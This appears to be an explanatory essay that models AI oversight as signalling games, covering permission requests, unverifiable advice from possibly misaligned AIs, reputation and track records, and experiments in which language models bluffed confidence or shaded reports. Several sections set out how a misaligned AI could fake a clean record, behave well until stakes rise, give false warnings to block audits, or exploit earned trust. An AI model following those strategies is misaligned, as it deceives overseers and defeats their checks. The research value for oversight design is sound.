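In the approval example, as the previous section showed, an AI that can act without permission gets the human the benchmark payoff of 0.5 even if she would refuse everything it asked about. If her prior of harm were 0.05 instead, she would trust the AI, and it would have no reason to ask. She would average 0.5, but a request she understood could have raised this to about 0.95. She therefore loses from pessimism when the AI needs permission and from optimism when it doesn't.

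Requests also lose meaning if the robot makes too many of them. In the lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati warn that a human will stop giving useful responses if an AI asks too often. In the warehouse, this can happen even to an operator who interprets every request correctly and never tires of being asked. The payoffs below are averages for an operator who minds.

| When the robot asks | Her probability of a hazard after a request | Her response | Average payoff |
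|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 49 |
| Only before hazardous retrievals | 1.00 | Stops the robot | 271 |
| Also before half of the safe ones | 0.46 | Stops the robot | 85.5 |
| Always | 0.30 | Trusts | −51 |

A robot that asks somewhat too readily is still better than one that never asks, because the human's prior is close to the threshold and even a weak signal moves her belief past it. A robot that always asks is worse than both, since its requests don't change her belief and each one reduces the payoff by 100.

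### How repeated rounds help

The slab describes a single round. Over many rounds, the operator can learn from outcomes, even if she never works out what the requests mean or understands anything about shelves. After a few toppled stacks, she may conclude that this robot's fast retrievals tend to go wrong. Once her probability of a hazard passes 0.34, she starts to oversee, and the robot has a reason to ask.

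How long this takes depends on how clearly the outcomes distinguish a hazardous retrieval from a safe one. The game's author proves a bound on the wait under two conditions. Every outcome that is possible in one state must be possible in the other, so that no single observation settles the matter. And the outcomes must carry some information, meaning that their probabilities differ between the two states. If the retrieval really is hazardous and the robot keeps playing, the operator's probability of a hazard then tends to 1, and the expected number of rounds before it crosses the threshold lies between

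L/η and (L + M)/η

Here L is the distance, in log odds, from her prior to the threshold. The information rate η is the average amount by which one outcome raises her log odds, and M is the most that any single outcome can raise them.

For a prior of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.34, L is about 0.18. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents happen in 20% of hazardous retrievals and 10% of safe ones. Then η is about 0.044 and M is about 0.69, so the expected wait is between 4 and 20 rounds. If accidents happened in 50% of hazardous retrievals instead, the upper bound would fall to 3.5 rounds.

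The first condition fails in the warehouse example. Safe retrievals never topple or drop anything, while hazardous ones do so 90% of the time. The first accident therefore proves that there is a hazard, and she waits only 1.1 rounds for it on average. She still loses an average of 840 per round while she is learning this.

The operator can learn this way only because the robot keeps making the same proposal in the same situation, and the proposal is hazardous every time. If each retrieval were instead hazardous with an independent probability of 0.30, years of accidents would only confirm her prior, and she would go on trusting the robot. She also cannot learn this way about a harm that nobody recovers from. The robot learns nothing about her, because an operator who trusts it every time never reveals whether she minds.

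The robot could also try to teach her by asking. In the repeated game, the human follows a lagged rule. She chooses between trusting and overseeing based on what she believed before the current request, and takes the request into account only from the next round. Suppose the robot asks in every round when the retrieval is hazardous and never asks when it is safe. The first time it asks, she trusts anyway, and the pair loses 940 if she minds. From the second round on, she knows about the hazard and stops every retrieval, with a loss of 100 per request.

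Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that the pair gives to a payoff one round later. Given a hazard, the gain from this policy over playing forever with no oversight is

(γ × 840b − 100) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the gain is 2,780. The policy beats playing forever when b exceeds 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 here. This threshold is higher than in a single round with an understood request because the first request lowers the robot's payoff immediately, while the benefit begins a round later. The value of b can exceed it only if γ × 840 is greater than the payoff lost by making a request.

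Playing forever is a weak baseline, since the operator would learn from accidents. The author leaves open how signalling compares with waiting for her to learn. In the warehouse example, waiting is slightly better. The first request adds to what she learns only in the 10% of cases where a hazardous retrieval goes well. In those cases, an operator who minds would otherwise trust for another 1.1 rounds on average, each costing 740 more than a request followed by a stop. The request is therefore worth about 82 to her (ignoring discounting), less than its cost of 100. With the rarer accidents above, where she needs at least 4 rounds on average to learn, a request would save her more than 2,000.

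The lagged operator reacts late, but she does know what a request means. An operator who has never learned the rule lacks that benefit, and learning it may be slow. Bordt and von Luxburg (2020) note in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that doctors have reported learning over time how to interpret alerts from systems that predict cardiac arrest. In their model, a machine has private information and sends a recommendation to a human, who combines it with her own private information and acts. The two share a goal and both see the payoff, but neither knows which decision rules the other is considering.

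Bordt and von Luxburg measure the total payoff that the pair loses while learning which rules work best together. If the two had the same information and knew each other's candidate rules, the guaranteed limit on this loss would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. If the human had 10 candidate rules, increasing the machine's from 10 to 1,000 would raise the limit by a factor of 1.4. When either party has private information or cannot see the other's rules, the worst-case loss grows at least with the square root of the number of machine rules. The same increase then multiplies this lower bound on the worst-case loss by 10, even if the human sticks to one fixed rule and there are only two actions.

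Letting the human tell the AI which rule to use brings the pair close to the best achievable result in the worst case. This suggests settling in advance what a request from the AI means. If the AI follows one announced rule, such as asking if and only if it knows of a hazard, the human has much less to work out.

### The earlier game, with full information

In Overman and Bayati's original game, the human and the AI have no private information. They move through a sequence of states that both can see, and a pretrained AI system that neither can modify proposes an action in each. The problem is deciding when to use scarce human attention.

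Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that if the AI raises its own expected payoff by playing in some state where it would have asked, the human's expected payoff doesn't fall. This requires two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either player alone changes policy, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The human's payoff can then be written as the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's policy. The second assumption, called ask-burden, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

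Suppose the AI gains 3 by playing instead of asking. The potential then also rises by 3. The human's payoff changes by the same 3 plus the change in the remainder. That change isn't negative, so she gains at least 3.

Both assumptions hold automatically if the players share a payoff. Overman and Bayati also describe an arrangement that satisfies the ask-burden assumption without a shared payoff. In it, the human can intervene only by shutting the system down. One of its conditions is that she values letting the action go ahead at least as much as the AI does. This rules out the case an overseer would worry about most, in which the AI values acting more than she does.

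When the payoffs are nearly but not exactly shared, a weaker guarantee holds. If each player's private component is at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch to playing that benefits the AI. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40.

The guarantee doesn't prevent the warehouse accident, because it compares playing with asking while holding the human's policy fixed. If the operator is going to trust regardless, playing is better for both the operator and the AI, by 100. To avoid the accident, both have to change what they do.

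The same trap exists with full information. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, the pair receives a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the AI plays and the human trusts in a dangerous state, they lose 50. If only the AI switches to asking, or only the human switches to overseeing, they lose 50.1, but if both switch, they lose 0.2. Overman and Bayati prove that when some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty, and neither player can lower that penalty alone while staying safe. However, two players who learn separately could still settle on a bad pair.

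The first experiment used a grid in which an agent had learned an efficient route before lava appeared at three points along it. The simulated human knew which moves were safe but not which direction led to the goal, so she corrected the agent with random safe moves. During training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 iterations, and the players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

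The starting point probably helped, because the human oversaw about half the time early in training, so the AI could discover that asking worked. In a single dangerous state with these penalties, the AI benefits from asking once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. In the warehouse, where requests carry a large penalty and the operator may not mind, she would have to oversee hazardous retrievals about 24% of the time before the robot gained from asking. If she always trusts the robot, it has no chance to gain from asking.

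The second experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which an AI assistant acts through tools such as email, payment services and smart locks, often on vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't say how much to buy. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the human, on 114 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. In risky states, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the "human" oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

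Those rates come from two models trained on the same reward, each given a description of the current situation. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work. A test of the warehouse problem would also have to hide the hazard from the overseer, so that the request is her only warning.

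## How far advice that cannot be checked can move the human's prior

The warehouse operator and her robot wanted the same outcome, so she could have believed all its requests if she had known what they meant. Overseers of real AI systems usually can't be sure that the AI shares their goal. In the approval example, suppose that with probability m the AI is misaligned and says "safe" regardless of what it knows, and that otherwise it tells the truth. The human can't check what it says.

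If the action is safe, she hears "safe" from either kind of AI. If it is harmful, she hears "safe" only from a misaligned one, which has probability m. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of harm after "safe" = odds of harm before × m

She starts at even odds and approves only if the odds of harm are below 1 to 9. She therefore follows the advice only if m is below 1/9, or about 0.11. Her average payoff from following it is

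0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × m × 9 = 0.5 − 4.5m

At m = 0.2 this is −0.4, so she does better by refusing everything, which gives her 0. At m = 0.05 it is +0.275, a little over half of what she would get from an AI she trusted completely.

At m = 0.2, the human is right to ignore the AI's advice, even though the AI is probably honest and knows the answer for certain. A better-informed AI wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that it knows everything. A less informed AI would make things worse: if an aligned AI had only the 95%-accurate test from the first section, the human would follow its advice only if m were below about 0.06.

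A longer message doesn't help either if a misaligned AI could have written the same one. Suppose the AI sends a forty-page analysis, and a misaligned AI always sends what an aligned one would send about a safe action. The analysis then can't lower the odds of harm below m times their prior value, which is the same limit as for the single word. To get past this limit, the AI has to send something that would be hard for a misaligned AI to produce, such as a claim that the human can check.

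The word "safe" persuades the human only because the AI might be aligned. If the human knew that the AI gained from every approval, the word would have no effect, as the first section showed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that this holds for cheap talk whenever the sender always wants the same action. Ballyk describes a mixed case much like this one, in which an adviser either shares the client's preferences or always recommends the same action, as a financial adviser on commission might. If the client expects a high enough payoff from that action, there is an equilibrium in which she accepts every recommendation, including the bad ones.

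### Priors and stakes

The same calculation works for any stakes. Let G be the gain from a safe action, L the loss from a harmful one, and O the human's prior odds of harm. Without advice, she refuses if O is above G/L. Hearing "safe" changes her mind only if

m < G / (L × O)

If m is above this limit, her prior determines her decision, and she refuses no matter what the AI says. The table shows the limit when a safe action gains 1.

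| Loss if harmful | Prior of harm 0.2 | Prior of harm 0.5 | Prior of harm 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 99 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 999 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.00011 |

If the possible loss grows tenfold, she can tolerate only about a tenth as much distrust. With even odds and a possible loss of 999, she would have to be 99.9% sure that the AI was aligned. It's hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in a system they can't check, so a careful overseer will often rely on her prior in the decisions that matter most.

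### Warnings and reassurances

If the AI says "harmful" instead of trying to persuade the human to act, she can believe it completely, because a misaligned AI in this example never says that. With the 95%-accurate test, a warning is 19 times as likely in a harmful case as in a safe one. Both results hold for any m below 1.

A warning is useful only if the human would otherwise have approved. Suppose her prior probability of harm is 0.05 and approving everything gives her an average payoff of 0.5. If she approves unless the AI warns her, her average payoff is 0.95 − 0.45m, where m is the probability she assigns to the AI being misaligned. That is 0.86 at m = 0.2 and still 0.545 at m = 0.9, so she should heed warnings even from an AI she thinks is 90% likely to be misaligned. Such an AI can stop her from acting, but it can't persuade her to do something she would otherwise refuse.

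The asymmetry reverses if the misaligned AI wants inaction. For instance, it might try to prevent an audit of itself by describing every proposed audit as harmful. "Safe" then proves that the action is safe. With a prior of 0.5, the human approves whenever she hears it, and her average payoff is 0.5 × (1 − m), or 0.4 at m = 0.2. She has to discount the warnings instead, since each one multiplies the odds of safety by m. If her prior of harm is 0.05, a warning lowers the odds of safety from 19 to 19m. She refuses only if the result is below 9, so she approves despite the warning once m exceeds about 0.47.

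The human overseer may not know which answer a misaligned AI would favor. If the AI has a 10% chance of always saying "safe", a 10% chance of always saying "harmful", and otherwise answers correctly, a reassurance divides her odds of harm by 9 and a warning multiplies them by 9. If she starts at even odds, a reassurance leaves her exactly indifferent. To learn more from the advice, she needs some idea of what goals the AI would pursue if it were misaligned.

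Warnings can also lose credibility because of what an aligned AI does. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences but fears being mistaken for one biased towards a particular decision. She therefore has an incentive to say what a biased adviser would not, even if it is false.

In the approval example, an AI can prove that it is aligned by giving a warning, provided the human believes every warning and never learns whether an action she refused was safe. Let m be 0.05, and suppose the next action gains 10 if safe and loses 990 if harmful. The human would ignore "safe" on that action from an AI she distrusted at 5%. An aligned AI that truthfully calls the current action safe therefore gains 1 now and nothing next time. If it gives a false warning instead, it forgoes the 1 but earns her full trust for the next decision, which is then worth 0.5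 × 10 = 5 on average, so lying is better for both of them.

A human who expects this can no longer take warnings at face value. *Political Correctness* shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information in equilibrium. This can happen even when she cares about her reputation only because she wants her good advice to count later, as in a repeated version of the game.

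### What a track record teaches

The human might be able to lower m by checking the AI's past work. Suppose an aligned AI never misbehaves, and she has a 0.3 chance of catching a misaligned one misbehaving in each case she checks. Each clean case then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.7. Starting from m = 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, five clean cases bring the odds to 0.25 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.042, so m falls to about 0.04. Following the advice now yields about 0.32 on average, up from −0.4 before the checks.

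A longer record of clean cases can justify following the advice at much higher stakes. Starting from m = 0.2 and even odds of harm, two clean cases are just enough for her to follow the advice when the possible loss is 9. She needs nine cases when the possible loss is 99, and sixteen when it is 999. If checking really worked like this, a few dozen clean cases would justify following the advice at almost any stakes.

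But the figure of 0.3 assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves in the cases she checks. If it behaves well until the stakes are high, its record is as clean as an aligned AI's, and she can't use the record to tell them apart. Even the possibility of such a patient AI limits how far checking can lower m. Suppose that half of the initial 0.2 is the probability of a careless misaligned AI, which she would catch as before, and the other half is the probability of a patient one. Five clean cases now reduce m only to about 0.13. However many more she checks, m never falls below 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is the most she could tolerate at the original stakes.

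To learn about a patient AI, the human would have to check it in situations that it can't tell apart from the ones it is waiting for, which may be difficult. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models comply selectively, depending on whether they believe someone is observing them.

### Cashing in a reputation

A misaligned AI might give good advice for some time before exploiting the human's trust. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this kind of problem for people whose motives are uncertain and who can show that they are reliable only through their actions. Someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so doing this for a time is worthwhile even for an untrustworthy person. Sobel also describes when such a person gains more by using that reputation to deceive.

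In a two-round version of the approval example, the stakes are four times as high in the second round as in the first. A misaligned AI gains 1 if a harmful action goes ahead in the first round and 4 in the second. After each round, the human learns whether the action was harmful, even if she refused it, so a lie about a harmful action exposes the AI.

In the first case, m = 0.05. If the first action is harmful, a misaligned AI can either lie, which gains it 1 but loses the human's trust, or warn her and wait. Waiting is worth 2 on average because the second action is harmful half the time, so the AI tells the truth. An aligned AI would do the same, so she learns nothing about its motives. She is still right to follow its advice in the second round, since m is below 1/9, but any betrayal then would come at four times the original stakes.

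At m = 0.2, the human's distrust changes a misaligned AI's behavior, and in equilibrium it lies about half of the harmful actions in the first round. If it always told the truth in that round, she would still put the probability of misalignment at 0.2 and refuse every action in the second, so it would gain nothing by waiting to lie. If it always lied about harmful actions, a correct warning would prove that an AI was aligned, so a misaligned AI would gain more by giving one than by lying.

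Hearing "safe" in the first round multiplies the odds of harm by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is just under 1/9, the point at which she is indifferent, so she approves, and her average payoff is 0.05. A correct warning lowers m, the probability that the AI is misaligned, from 0.2 to 1/9. She is then indifferent when she hears "safe" in the second round, and she approves half the time. So waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to a misaligned AI, the same as lying immediately.

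In a single round at m = 0.2, she could have gained nothing from the AI. The prospect of a more valuable second round makes a misaligned AI honest often enough for her to benefit from its advice in the first. Sobel's theory uses this benefit of reputation to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But a misaligned AI will have more to gain from her trust later. In Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of work by Sobel and later economists, early trust-building typically precedes exploitation.

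In this example, a single lie ends the relationship. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. An honest adviser then sometimes gives bad advice by mistake, so an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose the AI has the 95%-accurate test, and a misaligned AI misreports one in ten of its "harmful" results as "safe". It then says "safe" in 14.5% of harmful cases, compared with 5% for an aligned AI. Each time an action the AI called "safe" turns out to be harmful, the human's odds that the AI is misaligned rise by a factor of 2.9. But each correct warning lowers those odds by 10%, so ten correct warnings roughly cancel the effect of one such failure.

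A natural precaution is to start with small decisions and raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that this can be best for both sides. In their model, however, the party who may be biased is the decision-maker receiving the advice. If she is biased, she pretends not to be in the early rounds so that the adviser will keep telling her the truth. When the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes increase over time, starting smaller and growing faster the larger the conflict is.

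The advantage of starting with small stakes doesn't necessarily hold when the AI may be misaligned. Suppose m = 0.05 and there are three rounds with stakes of 1, 3 and 9. A misaligned AI tells the truth until the third round, then calls the action "safe" whatever it knows. If the same total were split equally across the rounds, it would lie about the first harmful action it saw, and the human would then stop listening. Her average payoff is about 4.5 with rising stakes and 4.7 with equal ones. Rising stakes get her more honest advice in the early rounds, but they also delay the lie until the round where it does the most harm.

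Some evidence suggests that people give up immediate gains to protect their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which a leader with private information recommended whether a group should invest. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers, but leaders still held back from recommending some investments that might have been profitable.

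All these calculations treat honesty as a fixed trait that some AIs have and others lack. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) does the same for people, with one type that never lies and another that loses nothing by lying. It justifies this with experimental evidence that many people prefer to be honest. For an AI system, the estimate of m needs another basis, such as knowledge of how developers trained it.

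### When the human learns only by delegating

An overseer often finds out whether an AI was right only if she acts on its advice. Arghal and colleagues model this in the Confidence Game. A user can do a task herself, which always works, or pay an AI agent a fee to attempt it, which is less of a burden than doing it herself. The agent earns the fee even if it fails. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two periods. The user is unsure of the agent's honesty and of its ability, meaning how often tasks are easy for it.

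Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 6, and the fee is 2. She nets 4 on her own, so she delegates only if the agent has at least a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, she needs odds of at least 4 to 3 that the task is easy.

If the human delegates only after a high report in the final period, every strategic agent reports high. A high report therefore multiplies the odds that the task is hard by m, the probability that the agent is strategic. This is the same limit as in the approval example. If half of all tasks are easy for the agent, she delegates after a high report as long as m is below 0.75. If only 30% are easy, m must be below about 0.32.

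Arghal and colleagues use "distrust" for the region beyond this limit, where she never delegates. The other extreme is blind trust, where the agent's reputation for ability is so good, and its honesty so doubtful, that she may think even a low report probably comes from an easy task and delegate whatever the agent reports. Its reports affect her choice only between these extremes.

Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then bluff by reporting high on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

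How much it bluffs in the first period depends on what a failure would do to her trust. The results are for a user who delegates only after a high report:

- If her trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.
- If a failure would end her trust but a success would not, bluffing wins the current fee but risks the next one. With a 20% success rate on hard tasks, the agent loses the next fee 80% of the time. It bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 0.8 times as much as the next, and on only some of them otherwise.
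- If her trust is so weak that delegating after a high report would end it whatever the outcome, the agent bluffs on every hard task only if the current fee matters more to it than the next.

In the middle case, once the agent is patient enough to hold back, more patience changes only how often the user forgives a failure, not how often the agent bluffs. The agent bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because she is then more willing to blame a failure on bad luck. A good record can therefore help an honest agent win work, but it can also make a dishonest agent less careful.

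An agent might also report low on an easy task. If the user then does the task herself, she sees no outcome that could count against the agent. Arghal and colleagues show that, in an equilibrium where reports matter, this can happen only if she thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Above that level of trust, the agent reports low only on hard tasks, so she can believe low reports as she believes warnings in the approval example.

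### What a language model did in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. The user was a program that followed Bayes' rule. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones.

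At those rates, a high report from the model is only about 1.8 times as likely when the task is easy as when it is hard, while a low report is about 26 times as likely when the task is hard as when it is easy. The model's reassurances are therefore much weaker evidence than its warnings, although nobody programmed it to follow a rule like the one in the approval example. In that example, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise the human's probability of safety from 0.5 to only 0.64, short of the 0.9 she needs.

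The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, on 72% of hard tasks where a fully strategic agent would bluff on all of them. Its predictions about the user seem to have been wrong. It estimated the chance that she would delegate after a high report at 68% on average, even where she was certain to, and it overestimated how much a failure would damage its reputation. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more.

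In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge for itself how likely it was to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. They also made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the model was 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident in the game. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% in it.

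These results come from a game that rewards the agent for every task the user delegates. They show how a language model can respond to such an incentive, but not how often deployed systems face one. A human user might also react differently from a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

Arghal and colleagues used the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate that a user who takes the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent reports, she could not recover 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need. A sceptical user can avoid some bad delegations, but she can't tell which of the high reports come from easy tasks.

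More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports does worse than she would with no agent, unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. Above 73%, she does better than a sophisticated user who allows for bluffing but has the wrong priors about honesty and ability. The sophisticated user turns down too many agents worth hiring.

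## What a biased adviser can credibly say

In the previous section, the human did not know whether the AI shared her aims. Sometimes she knows how its aims differ from hers, and they differ only in degree. Suppose she must decide what share of users should receive a new software release. The AI knows which share would be best for her but always prefers a somewhat larger one, and she can't check what it tells her.

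Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased adviser can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the most common version of their model, the state ω is the share that is best for the human, and she initially thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The AI observes ω and sends her a message, which is cheap talk, and she then chooses an action a. Her loss is (a − ω)² and the AI's is (a − ω − b)², so the AI wants an action that is b higher than the one she wants. Both of them know this bias b.

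Because her loss is squared, her best action after any message is the average of the states in which the AI would send it. If she learns nothing from the messages, she chooses her prior mean of 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Why exact reports unravel

Suppose b = 0.1 and the overseer believes whatever number the AI reports. When the best share is 0.4, the AI reports 0.5 and gets the action it wants. If she anticipates this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the AI does better to report 0.6. A different correction wouldn't help, because as long as she can work out the exact best share from each message, the AI gains by sending the message for 0.5 when the best share is 0.4.

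This depends on the AI being able to exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If b is 3/16 and the state is 0, claiming 1/4 leaves the action 1/16 away from what the AI wants, whereas the truth leaves it 3/16 away, so the AI lies. If b were below 1/8, the same lie would leave the action further from what the AI wants than the truth would, and exact honesty would be an equilibrium. When the state can take any value, the AI can always gain from a small enough exaggeration.

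### The coarse statements that survive

Suppose the AI says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at some state t. The human responds to "low" with t/2 and to "high" with (1 + t)/2. For this to be an equilibrium, the AI must be indifferent between the two actions when the state is exactly t, which means that the action it wants there, t + b, lies halfway between them. Solving for t gives

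t = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the split is at 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. In state 0.3, the AI's preferred action is 0.4, which is 0.25 from both. It prefers 0.15 in lower states and 0.65 in higher ones, so it has no reason to lie. The overseer's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no information.

The same reasoning shows how many messages are possible. Take two neighbouring intervals of lengths x and y. Her actions are their midpoints, x/2 below the border and y/2 above it. The AI's preferred action at the border is b above it and must be halfway between them, so y − x = 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the range when

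Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, the AI can use N messages only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. At b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the AI can use at most two.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Where they divide the range | Her expected loss | Reduction from 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 96% |
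| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | – | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, nothing the AI says is credible, so the human acts on her prior mean of 0.5 even though the AI knows the exact answer. At smaller biases, the AI can be more precise about low states than about high ones. This resembles the earlier result that the human can believe a warning more readily than a reassurance, because an AI that wants a wide release has less reason to invent a low figure.

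Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium has this interval form, both for squared losses and for a broad class of other preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in part of the original proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands. The number of intervals is finite because neighbouring actions can't be too close together. With squared losses, the AI's preferred action at a border between intervals is b above the state and halfway between the lower and upper actions. The lower action is at or below the state, so it is at least b below the preferred action, and the two actions are at least 2b apart.

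The AI gains nothing on average from its bias. With b = 0.1, the human chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, which averages to 0.5, the same as if she knew every state. The AI's own expected loss is about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting the state exactly, its loss would be 0.010, because she would always choose her own best action, which differs from the AI's by 0.1. Both do worse than this because she knows the AI is tempted to exaggerate.

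### When nobody listens

The table gives the best case for communication. At every level of bias, including zero, there is also a "babbling equilibrium", in which the human ignores the AI. If she will choose 0.5 whatever the AI says, it has no reason to make its messages depend on the state, and if they don't depend on the state, she is right to ignore them.

A decision governed by the overseer's prior therefore doesn't show that her interests and the AI's are far apart. With a bias of 0.01, the pair could use seven messages and cut her loss to 0.003, but in a babbling equilibrium it stays at 0.083. Both would prefer the seven-message equilibrium, since in this version of the model the AI's expected loss always equals hers plus b², but neither can switch to it alone.

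Wolitzky presents an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the most informative equilibrium instead. Suppose the state is 0 and the AI could convince the human of this. It seems reasonable for her to believe the AI when it says the state is 0, because it is biased toward higher actions. In the babbling equilibrium, the AI would prefer to convince her whenever b is below 0.25, because an action of 0 is then closer to its preferred action than 0.5 is. In the squared-loss case, the equilibrium with the most messages is the only one in which the AI would not prefer to do this.

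This argument has some force where a human is open to persuasion. It is weaker for an organisation whose reviewers have learned to skip the AI's comments, because a confession can't influence reviewers who don't read it.

### Bias in the approval example

The approval example has only two actions, which makes it harder for the AI to say anything useful. Suppose the AI's evidence gives a probability p that the action is safe, and the human considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her prior probability of harm is then still 0.5. As in the first section, she values harm at −9 and approves only if p is at least 0.9. The AI, also as before, values harm at −1 and wants to proceed whenever p is above 0.5.

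The two therefore agree in 60% of cases. But if some message led her to approve, the AI would send it whenever p exceeded 0.5. p would average 0.75 in those cases, and approving would lose her 1.5 on average, so she refuses. She refuses even when p is 0.99, because the AI would send the same message at 0.55.

The AI's advice becomes useful if its threshold for proceeding is close enough to the overseer's. If the AI weighed harm at −4, it would want to proceed only when p was above 0.8. The average p after a recommendation to proceed would then be 0.9, and she would be indifferent between proceeding and not. If it weighed harm at −6, following its recommendations would gain her about 0.041 on average, compared with 0.05 if she could see p herself.

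An AI that wants approval whether or not a proposal is safe can sometimes give a credible answer if the human asks it to compare proposals. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who gains equally from selling either one. The seller can't credibly claim that both are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better. Suppose the AI knows whether each of four independent proposals is safe, each has a 0.5 chance of being safe, and the human will approve at most one. If she asks for the safest, the one it names is safe unless all four are harmful. It is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, so she approves it and her average payoff is 0.375.

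This works only because the AI doesn't care which proposal she approves. Wolitzky notes that such equilibria may not be robust. If the AI even slightly preferred one proposal to another, that preference could determine its answer.

### What language models say in the adviser's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as advisers. Each model received the state to six decimal places, the size of its own bias and the payoff rules, then wrote one short message. The main tests used five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each. Some prompts included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, others stressed honesty, and others were neutral.

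The models' messages gave the reader far more information than they would in any equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored messages from 0 (no information about the state) to 1 (full revelation). The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, whose messages broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
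| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the state plus their bias rather than making vague statements. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a state of 0.40 as 0.52. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than is possible in equilibrium, though they reveal less as the two sides' interests diverge.

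A human who knew the pattern could subtract the bias and recover the state. Even one who took the number at face value would do fairly well. Her loss at a bias of 0.12 would be about 0.12², or 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. (She would in effect be delegating the decision to the AI.)

It is harder to say whether a model that writes 0.52 is lying. The message is false as a claim about the state, but accurate as a recommendation, because 0.52 is the action the model wants. A self-interested adviser would also write 0.52 to someone who believed every number, so the results don't show that the models were trying to be honest.

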